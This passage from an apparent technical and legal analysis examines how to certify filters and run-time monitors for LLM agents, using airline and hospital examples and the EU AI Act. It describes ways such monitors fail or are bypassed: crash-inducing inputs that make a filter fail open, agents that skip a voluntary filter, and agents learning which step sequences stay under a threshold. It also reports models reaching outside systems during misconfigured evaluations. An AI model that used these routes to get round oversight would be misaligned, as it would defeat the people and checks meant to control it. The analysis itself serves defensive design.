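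$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Operators could replace the judge with a fixed pattern, such as one that recognises credit card numbers. The filter would then be fully deterministic and the theorem would apply, but to a different policy. The filter would guarantee that no text matching the pattern goes to an outsider, but it would let the sentence about room 12 through.

For fallible judges, Ray offers a statistical guarantee instead. A judge gives each proposed action a score, and the operator uses a sample of known violations to set the score at which the filter blocks. If future violations resemble the sample, the method keeps the expected miss rate below a chosen target, although it may have to block everything to do so. Ray tested this on 23 judges with 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones. At a 5% target, the filter blocked everything with every judge. At 10%, a judge based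 on the model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions, but the filter blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

The small sample explains the result at 5%. Ray split the examples in half, which left 17 or 18 malicious ones for setting the threshold. The method needs at least 19 to guarantee a miss rate of 5%, even for a judge that catches them all. As with the 3/n limit, a perfect score on a few examples doesn't support a claim of a low error rate. The guarantee also weakens if an attacker can alter the text the judge reads.

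Ray shows that if a policy language allows rules with two counters that can both increase and decrease, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A program can always determine this for simpler rules, including spending caps and withdrawn access. A vendor of the assistant's filter could therefore offer checkable proofs for P2 and P3, but for P1 it would have to publish a measured miss rate and the number of examples used to measure it.

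## The filter as one part of a system

Premise 5 of the argument for certification assumes that every action the agent takes passes through the filter, since a proof about the filter covers only the calls that reach it. It also assumes that blocking an action leaves people no worse off. Both assumptions are about the system around the filter. They are reasonable for an airline agent with a dozen tools, but the first is much harder to defend for an agent that can write and run its own programs, and the second for one that handles urgent drug orders.

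### A simple monitor for a complex component

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this rescue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce run-time assurance, a design in which a monitor checks a primary controller's next action and a backup controller takes over if the result would be unsafe. The primary controller can be a pilot, a neural network or anything else that engineers can't fully verify.

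*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes the older Simplex architecture, which lets an advanced controller run only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, does this for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable, as they are for most commercial language models. Standard practice F3269, from the standards body ASTM, covers the use of run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of complex functions in aircraft.

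The design is appealing for certification because engineers can verify the monitor without verifying the component behind it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this work when the primary controller changes. An airline could therefore switch to a new language model and keep its evidence about the filter's code, but it would have to measure the false-block rate again.

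The monitor reduces the standards' requirements for the complex component but doesn't eliminate them. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical division in which the monitor has to meet Level A, the strictest assurance level, and the complex function has to meet Level C. A language model would probably fail many Level C objectives. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

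An agent's filter also lacks the recovery half of the F-16 system's design. That system flew the aircraft out of the dive, whereas a filter blocks the call, sends the agent an error message and lets the same agent decide what to do next.

Before giving a monitor credit for reducing risk, a safety engineer would want evidence that:

- it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the component it monitors;
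- its inputs are trustworthy;
- the component has no way around it;
- it acts in time;
- there is a safe state to fall back to.

### Independence and trustworthy inputs

Suppose the airline's agent proposes a forbidden cancellation in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 forbidden cancellations. If the two errors are independent, one conversation in a million ends in an improper refund. Now suppose a tenth of the agent's errors come from wrong booking times in the database, which the filter also reads. The filter misses all of those, so the rate becomes:

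$$10^{-3} \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 10^{-3}) \approx 10^{-4}$$

That is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse, although the filter's code is the same.

The airline filters that Reddy and colleagues wrote don't depend on the customer's story, but they use the same operational data as the agent, so an error in that data affects both. The filters would be even less independent of the agent if they took the reason for cancelling from it. Using one language model both to run the agent and to translate the policy into rules would also reduce their independence, because the model could misread an ambiguous clause the same way both times.

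More inputs can make a filter more useful but harder to verify. A hospital can easily verify a filter that compares a dose with a fixed maximum, but that filter could let through an adult dose that would kill a child. The filter could also check the patient's age, weight and kidney function, but any of these might be missing or out of date. Fenn and colleagues describe the same trade-off in aviation, where simple range checks may not be enough to tell whether an AI component's output is safe, but adding checks can make the monitor harder to verify.

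### Paths around the filter

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the filter, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the filter itself and could skip the call. Only enforced compliance supports premise 5, but a customer may find it hard to tell which kind a product offers. The paper describes a product from Kyvvu, a company with which two of the three authors are affiliated. Agents using the product call its policy engine before each step, but this counts as enforced compliance only if the surrounding program would never run a tool without that call.

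The airline can enforce compliance fairly easily by making its cancellation tool accept requests only from the filter and giving the agent no other access to the database. For an agent that can run its own code, Kaptein and colleagues treat complete interception as an unproven assumption about the architecture. For high-risk uses, they recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to anything outside it.

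Somebody has to configure that boundary correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

A filter can check every action and still make wrong decisions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a governance layer for robots and claims to prove that every action passes through it, but in 1,000 simulated trials the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions.

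### Acting in time

A filter that decides in microseconds may still fail the timing condition, because it checks only once, before the action. One check is enough for a database change, which is over almost immediately, but a robot's movement can take several seconds, and a person might step into its path after the check.

Qin and colleagues simulated conditions that changed during execution. Their layer's continuous monitoring reduced the share of unsafe actions that continued from 100% to 22.2%. Rival methods filtered actions beforehand equally well but detected none of the violations that arose later, while the new layer detected 61.3% of them.

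A check can also come too late even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car satisfies the constraint of not hitting the wall, but it can't stop in time. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the constraints now from a smaller safe set, C, in which the controller can keep satisfying them:

$$x(t_0) \in C \implies x(t) \in C \quad \text{for all } t \geq t_0$$

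Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t. The airline's agent can leave its safe set by cancelling a customer's only flight home before checking that a later flight has a seat. The policy may permit the cancellation, but afterwards no permitted action gets her home.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a safety controller that keeps a fallback available. At each step, it simulates the inputs that the main controller suggests and stores them if they would return the system to a region where the backup controller is known to work. If they would not, the safety controller uses the last stored sequence and then switches to the backup. The guarantee applies only if the system starts in a suitable state. A rule that the agent must secure the new seat before cancelling the old one also keeps a fallback available, but other actions, such as sending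 an email, cannot be undone.

### When the filter itself breaks down

Reddy and colleagues made their filters fail-open, so a crash logs an error but doesn't cause a false block. This is sensible in an experiment on whether filters help an agent finish its tasks. Kaptein and colleagues argue that fail-closed is the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. They also call for redundancy, health monitoring, and timeouts that end in a block.

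The less harmful choice depends on the traffic. Let v be the share of calls during a breakdown that are forbidden, M the average harm from letting one through, and D the average harm from blocking a permitted call. Failing closed does less harm if:

$$vM > (1-v)D$$

Suppose an improper refund costs the airline €300, and a wrongly blocked cancellation costs €20 in staff time. If 1% of the calls are forbidden, failing open costs an average of €3 per call and failing closed costs €19.80. If 10% are forbidden, failing open costs €30 and failing closed costs €18.

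A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. The safety case for a fail-open filter would have to justify both the costs and the estimate of v. The estimate is difficult to justify because breakdowns may not happen at random. If an unusual call argument crashes the filter, an attacker who discovers this can include it in every forbidden call, and v rises to 100%. The team would also have to show that crashes are rare and that someone would notice them, since an operator who didn't read the error log would see only a normal cancellation.

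Failing closed means the agent cannot act while the filter is down. If the filter worked 99.9% of the time, that would be almost nine hours a year. The airline could reduce the disruption by letting the agent look up flights but not make changes during a breakdown.

### When blocking does harm

A customer whose cancellation is blocked still has her ticket and can phone the airline, but a patient may not be able to wait. Doctors treat a dangerously slow heartbeat with atropine, usually giving no more than 3 mg in total. Atropine is also an antidote to some pesticides, and a badly poisoned patient may need many times that amount. A dose filter with a limit of 3 mg would block the order that could save the patient, and would block it again each time the agent retried.

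Removing the limit would let through a tenfold overdose for someone with a slow heartbeat, so neither allowing nor blocking is safe in every case. Fenn and colleagues note that the monitor design rests on an implicit assumption that losing a function matters less than getting a wrong output from it. Where the loss matters, they describe another design in which a backup takes over. In the hospital, the backup could be a doctor who can order atropine directly and get it within minutes.

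Engineers of physical systems often plan such a fallback. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a "minimum risk maneuver" when conditions, such as extreme weather, fall outside those covered by the system's certificate. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is usually to hand the case to a person. Misra and colleagues, who evaluate language models' advice to industrial plant operators, count "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. But these actions work only if somebody is available and has enough information. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer under time pressure may approve cases without properly checking them.

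An emergency override also creates a path around the filter. The hospital could limit this risk by giving the override to doctors and never to the agent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a check that nothing can bypass. The check is linked to a safe state chosen for the field, and a restart requires independent authorisation. The proposal's effectiveness is untested.

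### Permitted calls that add up to a violation

Suppose the airline lets any customer pay to upgrade. A customer with an economy ticket wants to cancel because her plans have changed, which the policy forbids. The agent first upgrades her to business class, which is allowed. It then cancels the ticket, and the filter allows this too because the record now accurately shows a business-class ticket. If the airline meant to exempt only tickets originally booked in business class, the two permitted calls have produced a forbidden refund.

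Kaptein and colleagues, whose subtitle is "Policies on Paths", argue that many of the violations organisations care about depend on a sequence, such as reading confidential data and then emailing someone outside. They define a policy as a function of four inputs:

$$\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function is deterministic and outputs the probability that the step would violate the policy.

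| Example of a rule | Inputs it needs |
|---|---|
| This agent may not use the email tool | Agent, proposed step |
| Check data for personal information before using it | Path, proposed step |
| High-risk agents need human approval before acting externally | Agent, path, proposed step |
| Keep the data of two departments apart | Agent, path, proposed step, shared record |

An ordinary access permission is the special case that does not depend on the path or the shared record. Most rules that depend on the path need only a few stored values, such as whether a person has approved the action or how sensitive the data read so far was. The airline could block the agent from cancelling a booking that it upgraded earlier in the same session. But the customer could upgrade today and cancel tomorrow in a new session, so it would be better to store the original cabin in the booking record.

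The shared record helps detect violations that involve several agents. Suppose one agent at a bank reads confidential details of a merger and then asks an agent on the trading side for information. Each has permission for what it does, but together they may breach the barrier between their departments. In Kyvvu's product, updates to the shared record can take time to become available for every decision, so the product may miss some violations when many agents act at once.

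Using probabilities creates a further difficulty. The policy engine combines the results of all its policies into one score:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Ten policies that each give a probability of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula treats the policies as independent, although several could be reacting to the same feature of one email. In Kyvvu's product, the scores are only severity ratings, because nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations.

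The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. It assumes that agents don't plan around the rules. Kaptein and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but fragile, because an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn which sequences stay below the threshold.

### Functional safety standards for AI

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It classifies AI by its role in relation to a safety function and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. One design it discusses is a supervisor that keeps an AI component within safe limits, which is close to what a filter does. A technical report sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a filter against it. ISO and IEC then began work on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose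 first part covers requirements.

A good test result can't replace such requirements. Misra and colleagues state that no score on their benchmark amounts to functional-safety certification or permission to deploy an autonomous controller.

### Two agents near physical equipment

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in public charging stations. A language model proposes a repair, such as restarting a lost connection. If its confidence score reaches 0.90, it can carry out the repair without human approval. Deterministic safety rules check every action first, and some actions, including high-voltage switching, always require a person.

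This resembles the monitor design but has two weaknesses. If a repair breaks a safety rule, the program looks for override conditions and may approve the repair anyway, so any assurance would have to cover those conditions too. The charger's firmware also contains a small language model that monitors electrical readings and can take protective action. Unless conventional hardware independently provides the same protection, the safety function includes a component that nobody can fully verify.

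Cherifi claims the system "aligns with" IEC 61508, but names no safety integrity level and says the software's certification is in progress. The CE mark covers the hardware that runs the agents on site. In a controlled test on 18,000 labelled incidents, the agents resolved 78% without human help, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. These figures measure the agents' repairs, not how often the safety rules would miss a dangerous action. Cherifi, who founded the company behind the system, ran all the tests and acknowledges that independent evaluation would help.

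The timing evidence is incomplete as well. Cherifi writes that safety-critical decisions in power electronics need a response within 100 milliseconds. The full diagnostic process took a median of 67 milliseconds, but 1% of runs took longer than 187 milliseconds. The firmware model started its response within 34 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Engineers would want a safety function to have a time limit that covers the worst case.

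The second system is a voice assistant that controls a car's windows, climate and navigation. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026) have a language model translate the manufacturer's policy into rules. Each response the agent drafts then goes through 25 deterministic checks. One rule requires the car to close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. The software estimates the state of the car after the proposed actions and reports to the agent which windows it still has to close.

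Another language model acts as a critic. It can confirm or dismiss findings that the checks mark as uncertain, but it can't overrule definite ones. This is a sensible way to combine the checks and the critic, because the critic's mistakes can affect only the uncertain findings.

The checks can still let a forbidden action through. A check that crashes reports no findings, so it fails open. The agent also has a limited number of rounds to correct its draft. If definite findings remain after those rounds, the agent revises the draft once more, and the published algorithm releases the result without checking it again.

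Bouchekir and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 benchmark tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded on all three attempts in 16 tasks and at least once in 24, compared with 15 and 20 for the organisers' baseline. These figures measure task success, so they don't show how often a forbidden action reached the simulated car. Each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the baseline. A driver might tolerate that delay when closing a window, but it is far too long for a function that must prevent a collision.

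## Whether a filter satisfies a legal duty of accuracy

Even if the first five premises held for some filter, it would not follow under the EU AI Act that the agent meets its accuracy duty (premise 6). Article 15 applies to a whole high-risk AI system, which would normally include the agent, its tools and the filter, and requires the provider to declare that system's accuracy. A filter can help with parts of this duty, but a certificate for its code doesn't establish how accurate the whole system is. Many agents, probably including the airline's, don't have this duty at all.

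### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the official text, which has five paragraphs. Paragraph 2 gives the Commission the job of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. The other four apply to the system:

| Paragraph | Requirement | What a filter can contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, kept up throughout the system's life | It stops some wrong actions | How often the agent does its job correctly |
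| 3 | Accuracy levels and metrics declared in the instructions for use | Measured rates of false blocks and missed violations | The accuracy of the agent's work |
| 4 | As much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | It contains some of the agent's errors | What happens to people when the filter blocks a call or breaks down |
| 5 | Resilience to attacks by unauthorised third parties | It limits what a manipulated agent can do | Attacks on the model, its training data and the filter itself |

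Article 15 doesn't define accuracy or set a numerical threshold for it. The "appropriate" level presumably depends on the system's intended purpose, since the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that purpose as important for assessing compliance with the high-risk requirements. The article also doesn't demand zero errors. A duty to declare accuracy levels would have little point if the only lawful level were 100%, and paragraph 4 concerns errors and faults that "may occur".

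A filter that blocked every tool call would miss no violations, and engineers could easily certify its code. But an agent with this filter would never complete a task that needed a tool, so the agent's provider could hardly declare an appropriate level of accuracy.

Paragraph 1 also requires the system to perform consistently in its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This does not mean giving identical outputs, so the requirement does not necessarily favour deterministic filters. The baggage filter applied its rule consistently, yet 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. An agent whose wording varied could meet the requirement if its success rate stayed at the declared level.

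Paragraph 4 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but doesn't require them. It therefore doesn't settle whether a filter should fail open or fail closed, and a provider would have to justify the choice by comparing the harm each could cause.

The same paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to deal with feedback loops. An agent that keeps notes could create one. If the baggage filter wrongly blocks a change and the agent records that the airline forbids such changes, the agent might turn away the next customer without proposing the call. The number of false blocks would then fall while the service got worse. It is unclear whether keeping notes counts as learning in the legal sense, but a provider should test for the effect either way.

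A filter probably helps most with paragraph 5, because a rule against external payments still applies if an attacker's text has taken over the agent. But the paragraph covers a much wider range of AI-specific attacks, including poisoned training data and theft of confidential information. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance, which is separate from how well the system performs undisturbed.

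### Which agents have the duty

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. It can also be a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party assessment.

Cancelling airline tickets isn't among the listed uses. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) uses an online shop's customer-service chatbot as an example of a system with only transparency duties, and the airline's agent looks similar. The airline would have to tell customers they are dealing with AI but would have no duty under Article 15. A hospital agent that drafts drug orders could well be high-risk as medical device software, and an agent that ranks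 job applicants would normally be high-risk under Annex III.

Classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, including in its advertising. Under the draft guidelines, if a vendor sells an agent for all kinds of business tasks, the agent's intended purpose includes high-risk uses unless the vendor consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. Customers can also become providers. If the airline adapted its customer-service agent to screen applicants for cabin crew, it would take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system.

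Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't avoid this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines extend to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. That also supports assessing the agent and its filter as one system. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Whether the filter is itself an AI system

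Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined solely by people. The airline's cancellation filter seems to fit this exclusion because staff chose the conditions, a programmer coded them, and the filter compares them with a booking record. On this reading, the filter is ordinary software and has no accuracy duty of its own.

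The opposite reading, that a filter can fall under the Act without using machine learning, also has support. Recital 12 counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI if they infer from knowledge that people have encoded, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition include expert systems among them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types that assessment bodies may handle and keeps a provision for high-risk AI systems developed without training a model.

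The first reading seems right for a filter that checks whether a booking is less than 24 hours old. It is less convincing for ToolGuardian's logic rules, which combine facts about a tool to infer whether an agent may have it. A filter that uses a language model to judge each call contains an AI system on either reading.

Rules drafted by a language model are harder to classify, because they weren't defined only by people. If staff checked every rule against the policy and corrected it, they could reasonably claim the rules as their own. The exclusion in recital 12 fits poorly if nobody reviewed the rules, even though the running filter may be as simple as a handwritten one.

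None of this affects whether the agent has the duty, because a high-risk agent is subject to Article 15 even if one of its parts is ordinary software.

### When a filter is a safety component

The Omnibus also redefined a safety component as a component of a product or AI system whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

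The hospital's dose filter meets the first test because its purpose is to prevent overdoses. The airline's filter protects revenue, and an improper refund doesn't make any property unsafe in the way that a burst tank does, even if money counts as property. The Omnibus also excludes AI systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of things like service efficiency, automation or convenience. A provider can't use this exclusion just by calling a system "automation", because an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies as a safety component.

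The high-risk classification applies only to AI systems, so a handwritten dose filter would probably have no Article 15 duty of its own, even if it is a safety component. Medical device law could still apply to it as software.

The text doesn't clearly settle whether adding a filter can change the agent's classification. A provider might argue that the agent's errors no longer endanger patients because the filter stops dangerous doses. Alternatively, the classification could depend on what the agent's failure would do without the filter, which would count later as a way to meet the requirements. The second interpretation seems safer, because a limit on doses wouldn't stop the agent from ordering a normal dose of a drug the patient is allergic to.

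### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union moved them through the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Article 15 unchanged:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | An agent that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | A hospital agent that counts as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

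Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) still gives these dates and notes that they are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the technical standards are late.

A system already on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For an agent, replacing the language model looks like a significant change. A monthly edit to one rule in the filter might not be, and the Omnibus doesn't specify which changes count as significant.

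Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, cars or, since the Omnibus, machinery. Its requirements are supposed to reach the manufacturers of these products through the laws for each sector. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where existing law gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

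Harmonised standards would make compliance easier to show, because once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission requested separate specifications for accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, decided to skip the final formal vote on drafts that get a positive result in the earlier consultation.

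Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286 was the first standard to reach the Official Journal. It covers quality management under Article 17, so following it creates no presumption that a system meets the accuracy requirement. The accuracy standard is still a draft, and official listings give it different numbers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy and robustness together as prEN 18229-2, with a date of January 2027, while StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy separately as prEN 18229-4. Both describe the standard as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a maximum error rate for refunds or drug orders.

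So far, the only shortcut to compliance with Article 15 covers cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements. A vendor could use this shortcut for its filter or agent without showing that it meets the accuracy requirement.

### The parallel proposal for aviation

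The requirements reach some sectors, including aviation, indirectly. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 15. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

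In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) said it expects developers to show that an AI system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared domain of use, that the data behind it are representative, and that someone will notice if its performance declines. It suggests that regulators ask, among other things, whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. These expectations are closer to measured accuracy than DO-178C, which has no error rate for software.

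The paper suggests treating AI tools that approved aviation organisations use much as DO-178C treats tools. If people rely on a tool's output for safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

EASA doesn't treat a human in the loop as sufficient by itself. That person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to take over. These proposals aren't final, and NPA 2025-07 doesn't replace DO-178C for a filter written as conventional software.

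### What 446 passing tests support

SafeClaw's *EU AI Act High-Risk System Requirements and Agent Gating* shows how a vendor might put premise 6 into practice. SafeClaw sells a filter for agents' file access, commands and network requests. Its page goes through Articles 9 to 15 and names a product feature for each. For Article 15, it offers three:

- 446 tests that "verify enforcement correctness";
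- no third-party dependencies, to remove attacks through the supply chain;
- decisions in under a millisecond, to prevent attackers from exploiting timeouts.

The tests are evidence about the filter's code. If they come from written requirements, they help to show that the engine applies a rule as its developers intended, and they could go into the technical documentation. Having fewer dependencies also removes some ways to tamper with the filter, which is relevant to paragraph 5. The speed claim is weaker, because a slow database or a lost connection can still delay a fast rule check.

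The page gives no accuracy level, metric or error rate, although paragraph 3 requires the first two. The 446 passing tests can't substitute for either. If testers had drawn 446 calls at random from real traffic and found no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 3/446, or 0.7%. But developers normally choose tests to exercise particular features, so 446 passes don't support even that limit. The tests also cover only the filter, and the declaration has to cover the agent.

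SafeClaw's own sample policy is for an agent that screens job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The agent may read anonymised applications but not personal details, and it may not run commands or use the network. A person has to approve the results before the agent saves them. An agent could follow all of these rules and still rank the best candidates last. Human approval wouldn't take the agent out of the high-risk class. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the classification depends on the system's actual influence on the decision, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

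The page also classes too many agents as high-risk. It includes those that access files, run commands and make network requests in healthcare, finance or employment. An agent that books meeting rooms for a bank would fit that description, but it isn't high-risk, because Annex III lists specific uses rather than whole industries.

*Article 15*, a non-binding checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, indicates what an assessor might request. It lists documentation of accuracy, error rates and limits, along with robustness reports, security tests and an alert when performance drops. It also includes a check on whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use. SafeClaw's test results could serve as part of the robustness and security evidence, but a customer would have to produce the rest.

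Customers may not discover this from online compliance checkers. Tao and colleagues examined 12 of them and found lower coverage of some duties, including robustness and cybersecurity. They warn of a "false sense of compliance".

A provider of a high-risk agent can demand more from its supplier. The Act requires a written agreement in which a supplier of tools or components specifies the information and technical access that the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The duty doesn't apply to tools that a supplier makes public under a free and open-source licence. SafeClaw's client code is open source, but the product also uses renewable keys and an online dashboard, so the exemption may not cover all of it.

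### A declaration for the airline agent

The airline could voluntarily publish an accuracy declaration, and a high-risk version of the same agent would need something similar. Published results don't provide the figures it needs, partly because Reddy and colleagues' audit of the airline filters didn't count missed violations. The figures below are therefore invented, but the 95% confidence intervals follow from them.

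| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| System | Customer-service agent, model version 5.1, with cancellation rules version 14 and policy engine version 2.3 |
| Intended use | Answering booking questions and cancelling bookings for customers in written chat |
| Task success | 440 of 500 conversations, or 88% (85% to 91%) |
| False blocks | 6 of 400 permitted cancellation calls, or 1.5% (0.7% to 3.2%) |
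| Missed violations | 2 of 300 forbidden cancellation calls, or 0.7% (0.2% to 2.4%) |
| How the airline tested | Random conversations from the previous quarter for task success; separate samples of calls, each about a different booking; staff who had not written the rules judged every case against the written policy |
| Rules covered | The conditions for cancelling a booking |
| Rules not covered | Baggage, compensation, and anything the agent tells customers |
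| If the filter breaks down | The agent can look up bookings but not change them, and staff take over |
| Known gaps | The filter relies on the agent's record of why the customer is cancelling; it doesn't detect an upgrade made in an earlier session to qualify for a refund |
| When to test again | After any change to the model, rules, engine, tools or fares, and at least every six months |

Task success measures the whole system, and a correct refusal counts as a success. The other two rates measure the filter's decisions on the calls this agent proposes. A single "accuracy" figure would hide the difference, since the filter could be right on nearly every call while the agent gave 12% of customers the wrong result.

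Staff judge the calls by the airline's written policy because checking them against the filter's own rules would miss some errors. Suppose the agent had recorded a change of plans as an illness in both missed violations. The filter would have applied its rule correctly to the recorded reason, so a count based on that rule would have shown no violations, even though the airline paid two refunds that its policy forbids.

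The rates also depend on how often the agent proposes forbidden calls. If a tenth of its proposed cancellations are forbidden, the share that end in an improper refund is:

$$0.1 \times \frac{2}{300} \approx 0.00067$$

That is about one in 1,500, or about one in 400 at the upper end of the interval. A new model that proposed forbidden cancellations twice as often would double both rates even if the filter missed the same share of them, so a change of model requires new tests.

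The airline should resist rounding the result to "no errors", because the first improper refund would contradict a declaration of zero.

A hospital could use the same layout for its dose filter, but it would need a much lower limit for missed overdoses. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders, the hospital would need to test it on about 3,000 different ones, representative of those the agent might propose, and the filter would have to stop every one. The hospital should report false blocks of urgent orders separately, because a low overall rate of false blocks could hide regular delays to antidotes.
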